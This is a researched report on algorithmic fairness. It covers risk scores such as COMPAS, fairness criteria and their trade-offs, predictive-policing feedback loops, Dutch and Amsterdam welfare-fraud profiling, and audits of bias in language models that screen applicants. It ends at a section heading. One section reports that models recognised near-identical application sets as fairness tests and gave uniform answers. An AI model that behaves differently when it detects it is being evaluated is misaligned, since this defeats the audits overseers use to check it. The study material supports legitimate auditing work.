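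Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Broward defendants to estimate how equalising false positive rates or detention rates across racial groups would affect violent crime. They built their own model of violent reoffending, without race as an input, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Compared with a single cut-off, equalising false positive rates raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single cut-off. Equalising detention rates raised it by 9%. But the single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

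Defenders of the single cut-off add that detention largely benefits the defendant's own community, because most victims of violent crime know the person who attacked them. A rule that releases more high-risk Black defendants may therefore leave more Black victims. This argument depends on the assumption that detaining someone does about the same harm in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the harm may differ between groups, and that different cut-offs may be justified if it does. They also accept that different cut-offs may be justified in lending if they would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

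A single cut-off is also unfair when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. Women who scored 7 on COMPAS were rearrested about as often as men who scored 5, so the tool overstated women's risk. Judges who treated a 7 the same way for everyone were therefore stricter with women than with men of similar risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would correct this by including sex as an input, and Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

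Calibration does not rule out deliberate discrimination either. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20%. An official who wants to free every white defendant uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores prior arrests and scores everyone at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the same 30% cut-off applies to everyone, but the only people jailed are the Black defendants scored at 40%. A bank could similarly score applicants on their neighbourhood alone, which would make a reliable borrower in a poor area look as risky as the neighbours.

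### The case for equal error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that lenders should bear the cost of uncertainty in credit scores, because lenders can collect better data. If a score predicts repayment less well for one group, lenders will refuse more of that group's reliable borrowers, who can do nothing to improve the score's accuracy.

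"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two standards. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay a loan, a lender approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups whether or not the people approved would repay, so a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another.

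A lender can meet these standards by changing the cut-offs without changing the model. For equal opportunity, it lowers the cut-off for a group whose reliable borrowers it approves too rarely, or raises it for another group, until it approves the same share of reliable borrowers in each. Equalized odds usually also requires some random decisions. The lender sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. Because the cut-offs depend on a protected attribute, the lender can face a claim of disparate treatment.

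Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate what each rule would cost a lender. They assumed a loan was worth making if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | How the lender sets cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate for non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
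| Equalized odds | Same approval rates for non-defaulters and for defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same approval rate for each whole group | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify under the race-blind rule than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap but reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit far more because the scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. The figures are better evidence of how the rules rank by profit than of how much a real lender would lose, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on one new loan. They did this partly because it made the differences between the rules easier to see.

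The two sides also picture different parties bearing the loss when error rates are equalized. It is easier to ask a bank to give up 7% of its profit than to ask the public to accept 7% more violent crime, and the bank can reduce its loss by improving the score. A court can improve its predictions too, but until it does, the harm from equal error rates falls on crime victims.

Hardt and colleagues do not treat unequal error rates as proof of discrimination. They construct two cases with identical statistics for scores, outcomes and group membership. In one, the best score uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the person's group. In the other, the best score uses wealth, which affects repayment directly. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but no calculation from tables like those for COMPAS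 can distinguish the two cases.

### When the recorded base rates are wrong

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova warns that many offenders escape arrest. She cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, especially for minor drug offences.

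Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000, and the police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. The recorded base rates are 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A model that predicts new arrests will give the first group higher scores on average. It can be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still imply a difference in offending that doesn't exist. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe would then come from differences in policing rather than behaviour.

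This objection weakens ProPublica's figures as much as Northpointe's. In the example, the 700 people in the first group with no new arrest include 100 who reoffended, and the 800 in the second group include 200. Flagging any of those 300 reoffenders would count as a false positive even though the prediction was right. Equalising the recorded false positive rates would therefore not equalise the true ones. The selection rate is the only measure in the table that does not depend on arrests after the score, which gives demographic parity some appeal to people who believe that the true rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by unequal policing.

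### Equality by making people worse off

A developer can close a gap between two groups by improving decisions for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second approach "levelling down" and argue that standard fairness methods encourage it.

Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 80 of every 100 future cases in white patients and 60 of every 100 in Black patients. The hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients until the program finds 70, and decides that going further would mean too many unnecessary scans. It could still make the rates equal by raising the cut-off for white patients until the program finds only 70 of their cases. Of every 100 white patients who will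 develop lung cancer, ten more would then miss out on early care, and no Black patient would gain.

Software can do this without anyone intending it, because many fairness methods select the most accurate set of decisions that satisfies an equality rule. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the prediction is least certain, and every group has uncertain cases. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore usually means changing some decisions in favour of one group and some against the other. Closing it only by raising the worse-off group would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

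Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. The methods closed gaps partly by raising the rate for one group and partly by lowering it for the other. Since one group gained, these tests do not show a loss that benefits no one, as the cancer example does. An image recognition study by Zietlow and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, provides stronger evidence. Most of the fairness methods in that study narrowed the gap while lowering the average true positive rate for every group.

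Reporting only the size of the gap can hide such losses, since the gap is zero whether a program finds 80% of cases in both groups or 50%. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum rate for every group, such as detecting 75% of future cancers. Reaching it would cause more false alarms, but the hospital would have no reason to worsen care for a group already above the minimum.

Levelling down is harder to avoid when places are limited. If an employer will interview only ten people, giving one applicant a place means denying it to another. The objection to levelling down is strongest in cases like diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient need not prevent another from getting one.

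### How large the trade-offs are in practice

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but a court or lender may accept small gaps. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria at once if developers allow some gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets, which found that the criteria often conflict less in practice than the theory suggests.

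Chouldechova's formula allows groups with different base rates to have similar rates on other measures. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, the true positive rates are 60% and 65%, and the false positive rates are 24% and 20%. The predictive values are then about 72% and 68% and the selection rates about 42% and 38%, so the groups differ by no more than five percentage points on all four measures other than the base rate. The formula does not guarantee that a real model can reach those rates, but *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) came close to that standard on real data. Its method aimed to keep groups within five points of each other on the same four measures, and it changed about 6% of decisions in the COMPAS data and 3% in a much larger dataset on American incomes. Even the best possible rule lost some accuracy, so the conflict was reduced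 but not eliminated.

The accuracy lost by narrowing gaps in selection rates varies a great deal between datasets and models. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the decisions of finished models to narrow these gaps, and could calculate the loss in five of its eight evaluations. On COMPAS the loss was at most 3.5 percentage points, and one model became slightly more accurate. On FairGround, three types of model all closed about 96% of the gap, but one lost 15.9 points of accuracy, another 14.8 and the third only 1.0. On student data, one model lost 7.6 points and its gap grew wider. These losses also include the effect of changing what the decisions were meant to optimise, so narrowing the gaps may not account for all of them. A developer who tries only one type of model could still badly misjudge how much accuracy would be lost by closing a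 gap.

Improving prediction may reduce unfairness more than adjusting cut-offs does. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats gaps on different measures as parts of one total. In its tests on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, more accurate models had a lower total, whereas existing fairness methods reduced some gaps by enlarging others. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data. However, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that some disparity is unavoidable when data are limited, and that more data cannot remove it all if the outcome is partly unpredictable.

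Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from making a model fairer may come from how researchers measure accuracy. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) discusses earlier work arguing that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false if the test data are as biased as the training data. For example, a model that restored the half point that biased raters took off women's scores would look less accurate when tested against those raters' scores. The Broward figures have the same weakness because they come from testing every rule against arrests.

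## How fraud and crime checks single out groups and distort later data

Fraud records, like the arrest records used to test COMPAS, include wrongdoing only where someone looks for it. This problem is called selective observation.

Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of each group commits fraud. The agency checks a random 5% of the first group and finds 25 cases among 500 people. It checks a random 20% of the second group and finds 100 cases among 2,000 people. The records now contain four times as many fraud cases from the second group, even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

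An analyst who knows how many people the agency checked in each group can correct the distortion, because 25 cases of fraud in 500 checks and 100 cases in 2,000 checks are both 5%. A model trained only on the people checked would also learn equal rates. But if its developers label everyone else as honest, and each group has 10,000 people, the model learns rates of 0.25% and 1%. Dividing by the number of checks fails when investigators choose people on suspicion. If they check people in the first group only after a tip-off, perhaps 20% of those checks will find fraud, and the group will look worse than it is.

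### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A feedback loop arises when an agency uses skewed records to decide where to look next. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police forces. The algorithm assumes that a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. Its only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

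No complete record of drug crime exists, so Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

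They then simulated what would happen if officers found more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Each day they added 20% to the crimes recorded in the targeted places and fed the new total back into the algorithm. Its predictions for those places rose further and further above its predictions for the rest of the city.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was useful for the test because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result depends on the extra 20%, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured, and not on the map of drug users.

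*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a police force with one officer and two areas. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each morning the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

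Let x be B's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or B finds a crime. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is then:

bx / (bx + a(1 − x))

Suppose visits find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and each area starts with half the balls. At first, 52.4% of new balls belong to B, which matches its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of all the balls, the officer goes there more often, and 54.8% of new balls belong to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually approaches 100%. If the two crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, so the force never learns that the rates are the same.

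The proof concerns the very long run. With rates as close as 10% and 11%, B would typically need billions of recorded crimes to reach even 90% of the balls. The drift can be much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does, because new records then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Oakland data by removing about 1% of the balls after each round. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two neighbourhoods, but that neighbourhood's share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

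Crimes reported by residents slow the feedback loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. If reports carry half the weight and match the true crime rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. Real reports may be less accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

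Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation on crime records from Baltimore and found that the feedback loop does not always work against Black neighbourhoods. When they used all types of crime, patrols in some cases drifted towards white neighbourhoods. They compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older approach that maps where recorded crimes cluster. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. They warn that the bias of PredPol's method tended to grow faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. The simulation treated recorded crimes as the true pattern of crime, so it could not measure any bias already in the records.

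### Correcting the records and checking at random

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the crimes that officers find in places they visit often. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force then keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves nine from each and discards the other 82. In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the right shares, though PredPol's predictions still fluctuated. It may fail if officers or residents record crime less reliably in one area than in the other.

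Random checks avoid the problem because the agency's earlier suspicions do not affect who is chosen. Suppose targeted checks find fraud 15% of the time and random checks find it 5% of the time. An agency that makes 1,000 checks and chooses 100 of them at random will find about 140 cases, instead of the 150 it would find if every check were targeted. About 95 of the 100 people chosen at random will have done nothing wrong but will still have to hand over documents or let an inspector into their homes.

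A hundred random checks are also too few to compare groups. An agency needs about 1,800 random checks in each group to measure a fraud rate of 5% to within one percentage point. It could instead check everybody, which treats groups equally but is expensive and intrusive. Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

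### Childcare benefits, SyRI and student grants

Dutch authorities have used risk profiles to decide whom to check for fraud. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to create such profiles for childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's account does not give the number of these parents the algorithm had selected, so the total reflects harm from the whole enforcement system.

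In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against another Dutch system, SyRI, which linked government databases to identify people for fraud investigations. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, the court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It did not base its ruling on discrimination. The law allowed the authorities to use 17 broad categories of data, and the government kept the risk model secret even from the court.

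The judges treated discrimination as a risk that made the lack of safeguards more serious. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and the secrecy would have made that hard to establish. They noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. It therefore could not detect fraud in richer ones, whatever its risk model contained.

The clearest evidence about a Dutch profile concerns student grants. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a scoring rule to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home but really lived with their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the full rule:

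risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The adjustment depended on differences between the ages in official records and was often zero. The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses to 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived nearer their parents generally received more points. For example, a student aged 19 or 20 who lived 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents received 65 points. With no adjustment, that student scored 78 on a low-level vocational course but 52 at university. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, and its staff used the risk categories to choose whom to investigate.

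The rule did not mention ethnicity, but it disproportionately gave high scores to students with a non-European migration background, who were more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents. The organisation Algorithm Audit established this link using national statistics. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a 61 million euro compensation plan.

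Holstege and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on migration. Their software sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into groups by education, age and distance from parents, to find those with unusually high or low rates of high-risk scores. The researchers used national statistics only afterwards, to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

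| Group found by the software | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| University students | 26% | 3% | 10% |

The method identified the students whom the rule affected most, which is unsurprising because it used the same three inputs as the rule. An auditor would still have needed outside knowledge to connect those students with migration. The re-audit also could not show whether high-scoring students broke the rules more often, because DUO had manually reviewed the outcomes for only 3,179 students.

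### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about such failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted a model that would treat groups fairly and flag fewer welfare applications than its caseworkers did, with a higher share of those flagged having real problems. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection.

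The city considered a model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. It tested the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reviewed the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. As in the COMPAS dispute, another measure gave the opposite result. Of the flags on Dutch applicants, 40% were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

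The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases. Counting each non-Western problem case as 0.83 and each Western one as 1.25 makes both totals 50. Swapping the weights for the cases without problems makes those totals equal too. The weighted data then contain no link between nationality and problems for a model to learn.

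Reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality in the test data. Full-time parents whose applications had no problems were already more likely to be flagged than other applicants, and reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not examined. Before the live pilot, *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

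In the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had problems, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has established why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal could be chance. For example, if the pilot had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a fair model would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

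In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project manager had wanted about another year to test and improve it. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply even to a model with no bias between groups.

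### Where gaps arose at a public employment agency

The Smart Check tests concerned one decision, whether to flag an application. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, that followed job seekers through a series of decisions. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, recorded between September 2017 and September 2022.

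The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer makes the final choice.

Women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time and better-paid jobs. An audit that compared only women's share of registered candidates (51.5%) with their share of those recorded as hired (49.8%) would have missed this, because the difference between those figures was not statistically significant.

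| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Some of the disadvantage arose before shortlisting. Minimum salaries for the vacancies matched to women were on average €1,147 lower than for those matched to men, and were lower in 15 of 20 sectors. Shortlisting widened some gaps. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already the majority, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

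Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from every stage, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Spanish candidates were also shortlisted more often than foreign ones, but the audit could not account for language skills or foreign qualifications.

The audit could not determine whether the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates caused these gaps. TalentClue's ranking method is secret. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of the filters or search terms they use, or of the profiles left out of the results. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience. The finding of equality at the end of the process is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

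The overall gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of all candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%, so the gap may have narrowed because of stiffer competition rather than fairer treatment.

### Rules, learned models and human choice

Some Dutch fraud profiles could be calculated by hand, and others used machine learning. For two decades, more than a hundred municipalities used the Fraud Scorecard, a spreadsheet and script that scored people on characteristics including education, neighbourhood, parenthood and sex (Lighthouse Reports, *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*). Rotterdam used a machine-learning model with 315 inputs. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city suspended it.

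Learned models and fixed rules both judge individuals by characteristics they share with others, and neither shows what unchecked people did. A model can copy bias from past investigations, while a rule contains its writers' assumptions. A fixed rule's results can still mislead officials, even though the rule does not retrain itself. If DUO checks mostly vocational students, most of the cheats it catches will be vocational students, which will appear to confirm the rule.

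The unequal effect of DUO's scoring rule went unnoticed for more than ten years, even though the rule was simple enough for anyone with the table of points to calculate a student's score. The table showed how the rule treated vocational students, but not how many of them had a migration background.

The evidence does not show that people choose whom to check more fairly than software does. In a trial in Los Angeles, police used hot spots chosen by PredPol's algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol's founders found about the same arrest rates for people of colour under both methods. This is weak evidence that the software was fair, since analysts and software may both have relied on skewed records. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial also did not examine how patrols would change after long use of the software.

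Amsterdam's comparison is more informative because the city measured wrongful flags by both the model and its caseworkers. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and migrants. Replacing the caseworkers with that model would therefore have changed who was wrongly investigated. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers in testing, but it lost that advantage in the pilot.

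Lum and Isaac argue that software makes unequal policing harder to challenge, because people can no longer expect a police chief to explain why officers are sent to a neighbourhood. Human decisions can also escape scrutiny. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias while developing the model, then went back to their process after the pilot without correcting that bias. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

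## Whether language models favour or penalise groups when they screen people

An employer who asks a chatbot to screen applicants hands over decisions that recruiters already make with some bias. Economists measure that bias with correspondence audits, in which they send employers matched applications under different names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conducted the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent about 5,000 CVs in reply to 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago (Chicago Booth, *Racial Bias in Hiring*). CVs with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15 (NBER, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*). A stronger CV also raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

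Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied a good deal between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women got replies at about the same rate on average, although some companies favoured men and others women.

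### The same test on language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of applicants for each. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model was given one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

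The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Its answer was yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues compare the model's gap with a smaller human gap of 1.6 percentage points, adjusted for employer and occupation.

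Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women and two showed no detectable gap.

| Model | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by sex (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
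| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

The gaps of 0.37 and 0.18 points may be due to chance, since neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap, 3.01 points, came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. A larger Llama model released a few months later had no detectable racial gap.

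Gao and colleagues present these results as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an earlier bias. But GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from 2023, so it alone represents the older generation. A reversal also fits poorly with a 2023 audit by Tamkin and colleagues, which found that Claude 2.0, a model of about the same age, favoured women and ethnic minorities. Audits of GPT-3.5 itself have reached different conclusions. It is safer to conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the model, and that the recent models in this test lean towards Black and female applicants, if they lean at all.

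### Rating people one at a time or side by side

Audits may also conflict because their questions take different forms. Lukk (2026) tested this idea on charitable aid in *FairFund-Bench*. He wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on real appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, and gave the claimants names that suggested their race and sex. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

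When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants also ranked slightly lower, though that gap could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants.

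The amounts models gave depended more on how obvious the comparison was. When the requests in a prompt differed only in the names, most models gave everyone the same amount nearly every time. When Lukk disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names across stories, the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

Some of that rise may not be bias, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and chance alone produces bigger gaps when the stories differ. Names also had much smaller effects than the stories did. For example, claimants with a stigmatised problem, such as drinking, received about $795 more if they said they were doing something about it.

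### A larger test that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each field had 12 basic applications, which appeared under 40 names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications.

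Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women against men, in each field and format. With that many comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they used a stricter threshold, which none of the 36 met. In hiring, the models said yes to 56% of applications overall, and the share of yes answers differed by about 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring and lending, by just under 0.05 points, about half the gap Lukk found.

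A null result is only useful if the test could have detected a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered 96% of the largest planted gap but could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. They also added thousands of hiring rankings after seeing the first results, and could then rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names. The test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty as small as the 0.067 places Lukk reported.

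The order of applications mattered at least as much as the names on them. In the more realistic rankings, the application listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect for any group, though the data are not enough to establish that order matters more. Similarly, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models with 210 CVs and six ways of asking for a decision. They found little or no bias from names linked to race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but the order of two CVs significantly changed which one a model chose. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give some surnames a steady advantage.

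The yes-or-no result contradicts Gao and colleagues less than it seems to. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. A one-point gap in one model out of five would move Vohra and Ravikiran's average by only 0.2 points. Their 12 hiring applications may also have included few borderline cases, the only ones where a name can change a yes-or-no answer.

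### When a model can tell that it is a test

In some of Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the models compared four copies of one application, each under a name from a different racial group. The instructions allowed ties, and the models gave all four copies the same rank every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models are especially cautious about race.

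In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these sets of near-identical applications as tests of fairness or bias. Employers rarely receive four copies of one application, so a tie between them is weak evidence of how a model would choose between real applicants.

Sets of applications that also differ in quality give a better test, because the models described only 2% of them as tests of bias. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers ask. When they offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, the models picked it for 70% of these disguised sets. But the models also picked it for 74% of sets with no contrast between groups, so including it among the answers probably led the models to choose it.

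The same doubt applies to Lukk's equal payments. The models may have recognised a test, copied the right answer to similar tests in their training, or treated equal needs equally. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in every ranking, whereas Lukk required a strict order. That requirement could explain some of the reversal in the aid study, because it forced models to separate people they would otherwise have ranked equally. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both effects went in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

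### Pay, descriptions and job adverts

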